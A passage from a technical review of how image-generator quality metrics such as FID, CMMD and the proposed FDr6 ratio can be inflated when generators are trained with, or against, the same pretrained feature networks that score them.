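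These results support Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' view that FID is reliable for tracking one generator's progress. It is not reliable for comparing finished generators of different designs, which is the comparison Stein and colleagues made.

Nierula and colleagues also looked at individual faces that went against the trend. Badly drawn glasses made faces from good stages look fake, and well-drawn glasses made faces from worse stages look real. Irregular skin and odd details around the eyes also made faces look fake. The researchers call these patterns systematic blind spots of FID, but the evidence is weak. They identified the patterns by inspection, and because FID describes a whole set of images, one unconvincing face among the 30 from a good stage does not contradict that stage's score. Their explanation is still plausible, because averaging over positions dilutes a flaw confined to one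 part of a picture.

CLIP's features are weak on texture. *TRIG* (2026) reports two studies in which people rated how realistic the textures in generated images looked. FID rose with the ratings, although a lower FID is meant to indicate better images, and KID and CMMD hardly changed. Captions seldom describe texture, and Stein and colleagues suggest that this is why CLIP concentrates on a picture's main objects. CMMD's agreement with people about Muse's images therefore does not extend to every aspect of realism.

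Stein and colleagues advocate dropping Inception from all measures for images, but they limit their conclusions to photographs of recognisable things and to images meant for human viewers. In Wu and colleagues' retinal study, DINOv2 predicted usefulness no better than FID did. Researchers have added the newer distances but still use FID. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (November 2026), for example, reports FID and KID, then repeats its main comparison with CMMD and the Fréchet distance on DINOv2's features. Its method has the best DINOv2 distance in all nine settings and the best CMMD in eight. In the exception, the generator works in a space built on DINOv2's own features, and the paper treats CMMD as the more independent measure there.

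## Generators trained against the features that judge them

The ResNet-34 that Lopez-Paz and Oquab used to score GANs played no part in training them. Many later generators lack this independence. Some GANs have an ImageNet network inside their discriminator, and in 2026 researchers found a practical way to train generators on the Fréchet distance itself. A better score for such a generator can come from better pictures or from a closer fit to one network's features.

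### Discriminators built on ImageNet networks

*Projected GANs Converge Faster* (Sauer, Chitta and colleagues, 2021) divides a discriminator's work into learning a useful representation of images and separating real from generated images within it. A pretrained network can supply the representation, but a discriminator with strong pretrained features tends to tell real from generated images so easily that the generator gets almost no useful signal from it.

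Their Projected GAN avoids this with a fixed EfficientNet, a compact classifier trained on ImageNet. Each real or generated image goes through three stages:

1. The EfficientNet computes feature maps at four depths, on grids from 64 by 64 positions down to 8 by 8.
2. Layers with fixed random weights mix the channels at each depth, then mix the depths with one another.
3. Four small discriminators, one for each depth, learn to tell real from generated images using the mixed maps.

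The objective is the usual GAN objective, summed over the four depths, with the mixed maps $P_l(x)$ in place of the image $x$:

$$\min_G \max_{\{D_l\}} \sum_{l=1}^{4} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D_l(P_l(x))] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D_l(P_l(G(z))))] \Big)$$

The features are mixed because a discriminator might otherwise rely on a few prominent ones and ignore the rest. On photographs of churches, four discriminators without mixing gave a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) 1.15 times that of an ordinary pixel discriminator. Mixing lowered the FID to 0.24 times the pixel discriminator's.

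Sauer and colleagues proved that, under ideal conditions, the best generator matches the distribution of real images in each of the four feature spaces. The theorem does not guarantee that the distributions of the images themselves match, because none of the four discriminators can penalise a difference between real and generated images that the EfficientNet discards.

The gains in FID were large. On images of churches, the Projected GAN reached an FID of 3.18 in less than three hours, after training on 1.1 million images, while StyleGAN2 needed five days and 88 million images to reach 3.39. Sauer and colleagues reported the best FID so far on 22 datasets, including paintings and Pokémon drawings, which look very different from ImageNet photographs. Most of the improvement came from greater variety in the generated images.

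Sauer and colleagues also described two recurring faults in the Projected GAN's images. Some animals were rendered well but looked like cut-outs on a blurry or bland background. They suggest that the ImageNet network causes this, since such classifiers lose little accuracy when the background is removed. On faces, the model sometimes produced wrong proportions and other artefacts even when its FID was among the best.

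Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Ensembling Off-the-shelf Models for GAN Training*, kept the ordinary discriminator and added pretrained networks to it, each with a small trainable classifier on top. Training with only the pretrained networks diverged. To choose among eight networks, they used the classifier two-sample test, which usually compares generators, to compare feature extractors on a fixed generator. For each network, they trained a linear classifier to separate real from generated images by their features, and they picked the network whose classifier had the lowest error on held-out images. After further training, they repeated the search and added a second network, then a third.

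The table gives results for generators trained on only 1,000 photographs. The last column comes from a test in which 50 people per dataset saw pairs of images made from the same noise, for six seconds each, and chose the more realistic one.

| Photographs | FID, StyleGAN2-ADA | FID with three added networks | Share of choices for the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 19.57 | 10.58 | 53.8% |
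| Churches | 19.66 | 9.56 | 60.5% |
| Cats | 41.14 | 12.19 | 63.5% |

On all three datasets, people and FID agreed on which version was better. But on faces, FID fell by almost half, while people chose the better-scoring version only slightly more than half the time. Part of the improvement in FID could come from greater variety, which comparing pairs does not measure.

The gain depended on what the added networks had learned. On the 1,000 faces, adding only a trained CLIP network lowered FID to 11.63, while the same network with random weights lowered it only to 19.10. With all the available photographs, FID improved from 6.86 to 3.98 on cats and from 4.28 to 1.72 on churches, but it did not improve on faces.

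Both teams left Inception-v3 out of their discriminators because FID uses it. This only partly works, because ImageNet classifiers resemble one another. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues resampled generated faces to lower FID, the same distance computed with ResNet-50's features also fell, by 37%.

### Similar FID, worse faces

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested whether a discriminator that uses ImageNet-trained features makes FID misleading. They trained a Projected GAN with a FastGAN generator on FFHQ faces and compared it with a StyleGAN2 that had roughly the same FID and similar recall. The Projected FastGAN produced many more distorted faces. The Fréchet distance computed on CLIP features differed by about 40% between the two models, in StyleGAN2's favor. In an earlier preference study by Sauer and colleagues, participants also judged the Projected FastGAN's faces to be lower in quality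 and less diverse than StyleGAN2's.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to an accidental leak of ImageNet features. The EfficientNet responds to ImageNet's categories, so the discriminators that use its features push the generator to reproduce whatever in the photographs resembles those categories, such as seat belts and bow ties. This improves FID even if the faces are no better.

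The comparison is good evidence that FID was too favourable to the Projected FastGAN, but weaker evidence of why. The two GANs differ in their generators as well as their discriminators, and Kynkäänniemi and colleagues did not train the same generator against features from a network trained without ImageNet labels. Sauer and colleagues had run a similar test on images of churches. The FID was 4.40 when the discriminator used features from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels, and 3.80 when it used features from a ResNet-50 trained by CLIP's method. The discriminator's features therefore do not have to come from ImageNet labels for the generator to reach a low FID, and a leak of ImageNet's categories cannot explain all of the gain.

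The mismatch also occurs in images other than faces. In Stein and colleagues' study, the two GANs with low FIDs but unconvincing bedrooms were both projected GANs. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues suspect similar interference when developers use ImageNet classifiers to select training images or guide sampling.

### Attacks on the Inception network

A more direct way to improve the score is to alter finished images, as Barratt and Sharma did for the Inception Score and Chen did for FID using noise. In *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022) studied attacks that change pixels to manipulate scores that depend on the Inception network.

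Alfarra and colleagues proposed R-FID as a defence. It replaces the network with an Inception trained to resist small changes to its input. *Adversarial training* alters the training images so that the network is likely to misclassify them, then teaches it to classify them correctly. Stronger alterations make the network more resistant to attacks but less accurate on ordinary photographs. Alfarra and colleagues hoped that R-FID would also respond more to visual quality. But the robust network still learns ImageNet's categories, so adversarial training does not address the mismatch between those categories and a dataset of faces.

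### FID as a training loss

Every term in the formula for FID is differentiable, so a program can in principle work out how each pixel of a generated image affects the score and adjust the generator accordingly. But a reliable FID needs about 50,000 images, and a training step that tracked the effect of every weight on all of them would take far too much memory and computation. A typical batch has between 64 and 1,024 images. Even 1,024 images are too few to determine a covariance matrix for 2,048 features, because the estimate has zero variance in more than half of the directions.

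Earlier attempts computed the distance from a single batch. When Yang and colleagues tried this on a small generator, its FID got worse, from 3.31 to 3.84. Their solution, *FD-loss*, estimates the statistics from many recent images but adjusts the generator using only the newest ones. In the first version, each training step works as follows:

1. The generator turns random noise into 1,024 images.
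2. A fixed extractor computes their features.
3. The program adds these features to a queue of, say, 50,000 recent ones and drops the oldest.
4. It computes the Fréchet distance between the queue and the training photographs.
5. It adjusts the generator's weights to reduce this distance, treating the older features as constants.

The second version stores no individual features. It keeps a running average of the feature vectors, $\mu$, and one of their products, $M$, and updates both after each batch:

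$$\mu^{(t)} = \beta\,\mu^{(t-1)} + (1-\beta)\,\mu_{\text{batch}}, \qquad M^{(t)} = \beta\,M^{(t-1)} + (1-\beta)\,M_{\text{batch}}$$

The covariance is then $\Sigma = M - \mu\mu^\top$. With $\beta = 0.999$, which worked best, a new batch contributes 0.1% to each average, and only this part affects the generator's weights. The program uses real photographs only once, to compute the mean and covariance of their features.

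The bow-tie feature from the resampling example shows what the loss rewards. Its mean and standard deviation are 0.2 and 0.4 for the photographs, and 0.1 and 0.3 for the $N$ generated images in the queue. The derivative of the Fréchet distance with respect to the feature $f_i$ of one generated image is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{FD}}{\partial f_i} = -\frac{2}{N}\Big[(\mu_r-\mu_g) + (\sigma_r-\sigma_g)\,\frac{f_i-\mu_g}{\sigma_g}\Big]$$

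The derivative of the loss with respect to this feature is −0.8/N for an image with a bow tie and −0.13/N for one without. The loss therefore pushes the feature up in every new image, about six times as hard in those that already have a bow tie. How well the face above the bow tie is drawn does not affect this feature.

Yang and colleagues did not train generators from scratch with FD-loss. They took finished ones and trained them further. Their small test model, pMF-B, makes an image in a single pass. The number of recent images mattered a great deal:

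| Source of the statistics | FID of pMF-B |
|---|---|
| Before FD-loss | 3.31 |
| Current batch only | 3.84 |
| Queue of 5,000 | 1.05 |
| Queue of 50,000 | 0.89 |
| Queue of 500,000 | 1.22 |
| Running average, β = 0.999 | 0.81 |

The longest queue did worse because it held features from many steps earlier, when the generator was different. After longer training, the largest models from three families of generators all reached an FID of 0.72.

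FD-loss can also reduce the number of steps needed to generate an image. JiT-L normally needs 50 denoising steps, and its FID is 2.59 with all 50 but 291.59 with only one. After training with FD-loss, its one-step FID was 0.77. Yang and colleagues applied the method to the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium as well. The one-step versions produced images that resembled their reference images, which were photographic for one version and illustration-like for the other.

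### The ratio FDr6

ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs have an FID of 1.68 against the training photographs. The best generators have lower FIDs, so by this measure their images are better than real ones. Yang and colleagues considered this a fault of the measure and proposed averaging over several feature extractors.

To put the extractors on one scale, they divide the distance of the generated images $G$ from the training set $T$ by that of the validation photographs $V$, as *AdvFD* also does:

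$$\mathrm{FDr}_{\phi}(G) = \frac{\mathrm{FD}_{\phi}(G,T)}{\mathrm{FD}_{\phi}(V,T)}, \qquad \mathrm{FDr}^6(G) = \frac16\sum_{i=1}^{6}\mathrm{FDr}_{\phi_i}(G)$$

The six extractors $\phi_i$ are Inception-v3, ConvNeXt-v2, DINOv2, MAE, and two networks trained with captions, CLIP and SigLIP 2. Validation photographs have a ratio of exactly 1, and a ratio of 2 means the generated images are twice as far from the training set as the validation photographs are.

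Yang and colleagues then trained pMF-B with the Fréchet distance on one extractor at a time. None of the versions in the table used CLIP in training.

| Extractor used for FD-loss | FID | FDr6 | Ratio on CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 3.31 | 13.70 | 23.30 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.81 | 10.81 | 21.07 |
| ConvNeXt-v2 | 1.64 | 8.46 | 19.66 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 8.47 | 15.83 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 6.63 | 13.19 |
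| SigLIP 2 | 7.71 | 5.85 | 10.84 |
| SigLIP 2, Inception-v3 and MAE | 0.94 | 4.20 | 9.81 |
| Validation photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Training on SigLIP 2 more than doubled FID and cut FDr6 by more than half. Part of the drop in FDr6 is automatic, because SigLIP 2 is one of its six extractors. The average ratio on the other five still fell from 10.2 to 6.3, although the ratios on Inception and ConvNeXt rose. Yang and colleagues found that the generators trained on the newer networks drew objects with better structure than the generator with the lowest FID.

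FDr6 also showed failures that FID did not. The generator trained with a queue of 500,000 had a better FID than the original but a worse FDr6 (17.67 against 13.70). JiT-L had a better FID in one step than in 50 after training on Inception's features alone, but its FDr6 rose from 10.73 to 12.86. Yang and colleagues report that such versions may show artefacts. The generator they deliberately over-optimised for Inception-based scores had an FDr6 of 50.66.

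They do not present FDr6 as a substitute for human evaluation. FDr6 depends on the choice of the six networks and, like FID, uses only means and covariances. They also believe that generated images have flaws that none of the extractors they tried can detect.

### The human preference study

To check their results, Yang and colleagues showed 17 participants pairs of 3 by 3 grids of images from the same ImageNet category and asked which grid had higher visual fidelity. Participants could also call a tie, which counted as half a vote for each grid. The study collected 2,929 valid votes.

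One part of the study compared images that generators made from the same noise before and after training with FD-loss. Participants preferred the images made after training in all three families of generators. The other part compared generated images with validation photographs. pMF-H, the largest model in its family, did best after training with FD-loss, but participants still chose the photographs more often.

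The second result supports FDr6 over FID. pMF-H had a better FID than the photographs (0.77 against 1.68) but a worse FDr6 (1.89 against 1). The first result favors neither measure, because training had improved both. All the newly trained generators in the study used the combination of SigLIP 2, Inception and MAE. Participants never compared a generator trained on Inception alone with one trained on SigLIP 2 alone, so the only evidence that the generator with the lowest FID did not make the best pictures is the researchers' own inspection.

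### How a generator can score better than photographs

pMF-H beat the validation photographs on FID and also on precision (0.77 against 0.75) and recall (0.68 against 0.66), both measured on Inception's features. A generated image cannot be more real than a photograph, so these numbers need another explanation.

A faithful generator could get a lower value than the validation photographs' 1.68. That value is the distance between two particular sets of photographs, and part of it comes from the limited number of images. Another part may come from the Inception network having been trained on the photographs that serve as the reference set. The network responds differently to these than to new photographs, as the training photographs' much higher Inception Score in the BigGAN study showed.

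Suppose a feature averages 1.00 over the training photographs but only 0.90 over the validation photographs, because the network has never trained on them. A generator fitted to the training average might reach 0.98. Its squared distance from that average is 0.0004, which is 25 times smaller than the 0.01 for the real validation photographs.

The six ratios for pMF-H are consistent with this. It scored better than the validation photographs on Inception (0.46), ConvNeXt (0.57) and MAE (0.35), which were all trained on ImageNet's 1,000-category photographs, and worse on DINOv2 (1.74), SigLIP 2 (2.46) and CLIP (5.77), which learned mainly or entirely from other images. The ratios don't prove the explanation, because FD-loss had directly optimised the Inception and MAE distances, though not the ConvNeXt distance. Yang and colleagues did not test the explanation and suggest only that some feature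 spaces are easier to saturate than others.

Generated images can also score lower than the photographs without any such effect. A less varied set of images has a smaller sampling error, and a generator can match the mean and covariance while differing in other ways, as Chen's noise images did.

### Uptake in late 2026

Other researchers soon began using FDr6. *FeaTok* (Zhang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the main measure for a generator that builds an image from a sequence of discrete codes. Most such systems learn the codes by reconstructing pixels, but FeaTok learns them by reconstructing the features of a pretrained network. With guidance, the best large version had an FDr6 of 3.08, compared with 4.11 for BAR-L, the best earlier generator of this type.

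BAR-L would have ranked ahead of FeaTok on Inception's features alone, with a ratio of 0.61 against 1.09. FeaTok did better on four of the other five extractors and slightly worse on ConvNeXt, so its lead depends on averaging across extractors. FeaTok also did better than the earlier generators when the researchers scored the images with three models trained to predict human preferences, though they did not ask people directly.

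FD-loss has spread to image restoration. Jie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient Training Paradigm for Image Restoration via Improved Fréchet Loss*, trained a program that repairs degraded photographs in one pass. FD-loss uses one feature vector per image, which can hide a flaw in a small area, so they added a second distance on the features of individual patches. FD-loss also compares only whole sets of images, so it does not tie a restored photograph to its own original.

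For the second problem, they mixed each image's features $f$ into the running averages. Both the restored image and its original get a mean of the form $\alpha\bar\mu + (1-\alpha)f$, where $\bar\mu$ is the running average of restored images or of originals. If the two running averages are equal, the squared difference between the means is

$$(1-\alpha)^2\,\lVert f_{\text{restored}} - f_{\text{original}}\rVert^2$$

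This combines a perceptual loss on a single pair with a distance between distributions. When Jie and colleagues shuffled the originals within each batch, so that each restored image was paired with the wrong original, the subjects' appearance visibly changed.

Jie and colleagues asked 24 people to choose the best of four restorations for each of 20 degraded photographs. Their program won 40.6% of the votes, and the other three won 29.6%, 20.4% and 9.4%. It also did well on automatic quality ratings, but these are less independent than the votes because one of the three extractors in the loss is a network built to rate image quality. Like Yang and colleagues, they note that means and covariances may miss subtle errors of texture, and that fixed extractors may not capture everything that matters to a viewer.

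### What averaging over extractors changes

A generator is less likely to score well by accident on an average over six extractors than on FID, but the six do not contribute equally. For the original pMF-B, the ratios on SigLIP 2 and CLIP make up 66% of the total, and the ratio on Inception makes up 2%. Halving this generator's FID would lower its FDr6 by less than 0.2. In practice FDr6 mostly measures distance on two caption-trained networks, and CLIP's features, at least, are weak on texture.

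Optimising the average also erodes it. The three extractors used in training pMF-H are half of the six that score it, and the two halves can be averaged separately:

| | Before FD-loss | After FD-loss |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2, Inception, MAE (used in training) | 7.65 | 1.09 |
| DINOv2, ConvNeXt, CLIP (not used) | 6.09 | 2.69 |

The ratio fell by 86% on the extractors used in the loss and by 56% on the others. The 56% drop is good evidence of a real improvement, because the loss did not use those networks and the drop is consistent with the human votes. The gap between the two drops roughly indicates how much the extractors in the loss now overstate the gain. If developers trained on all six extractors, the average ratio could fall below 1, as FID already has, while people still preferred photographs.

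Averaging therefore postpones the problem unless some extractors are kept out of training, and even those may be too similar to the ones used in training. CLIP and SigLIP 2 both learned from captions, so a generator trained on one may score better on the other for reasons that have little to do with image quality. FeaTok is a milder case because some of its versions learned their codes from DINOv2 or SigLIP 2, which are among the six extractors. Its large SigLIP 2 version gained no obvious advantage, since its guided ratio on SigLIP 2's features was 6.07, compared with 5.28 for the version built on DINOv3.
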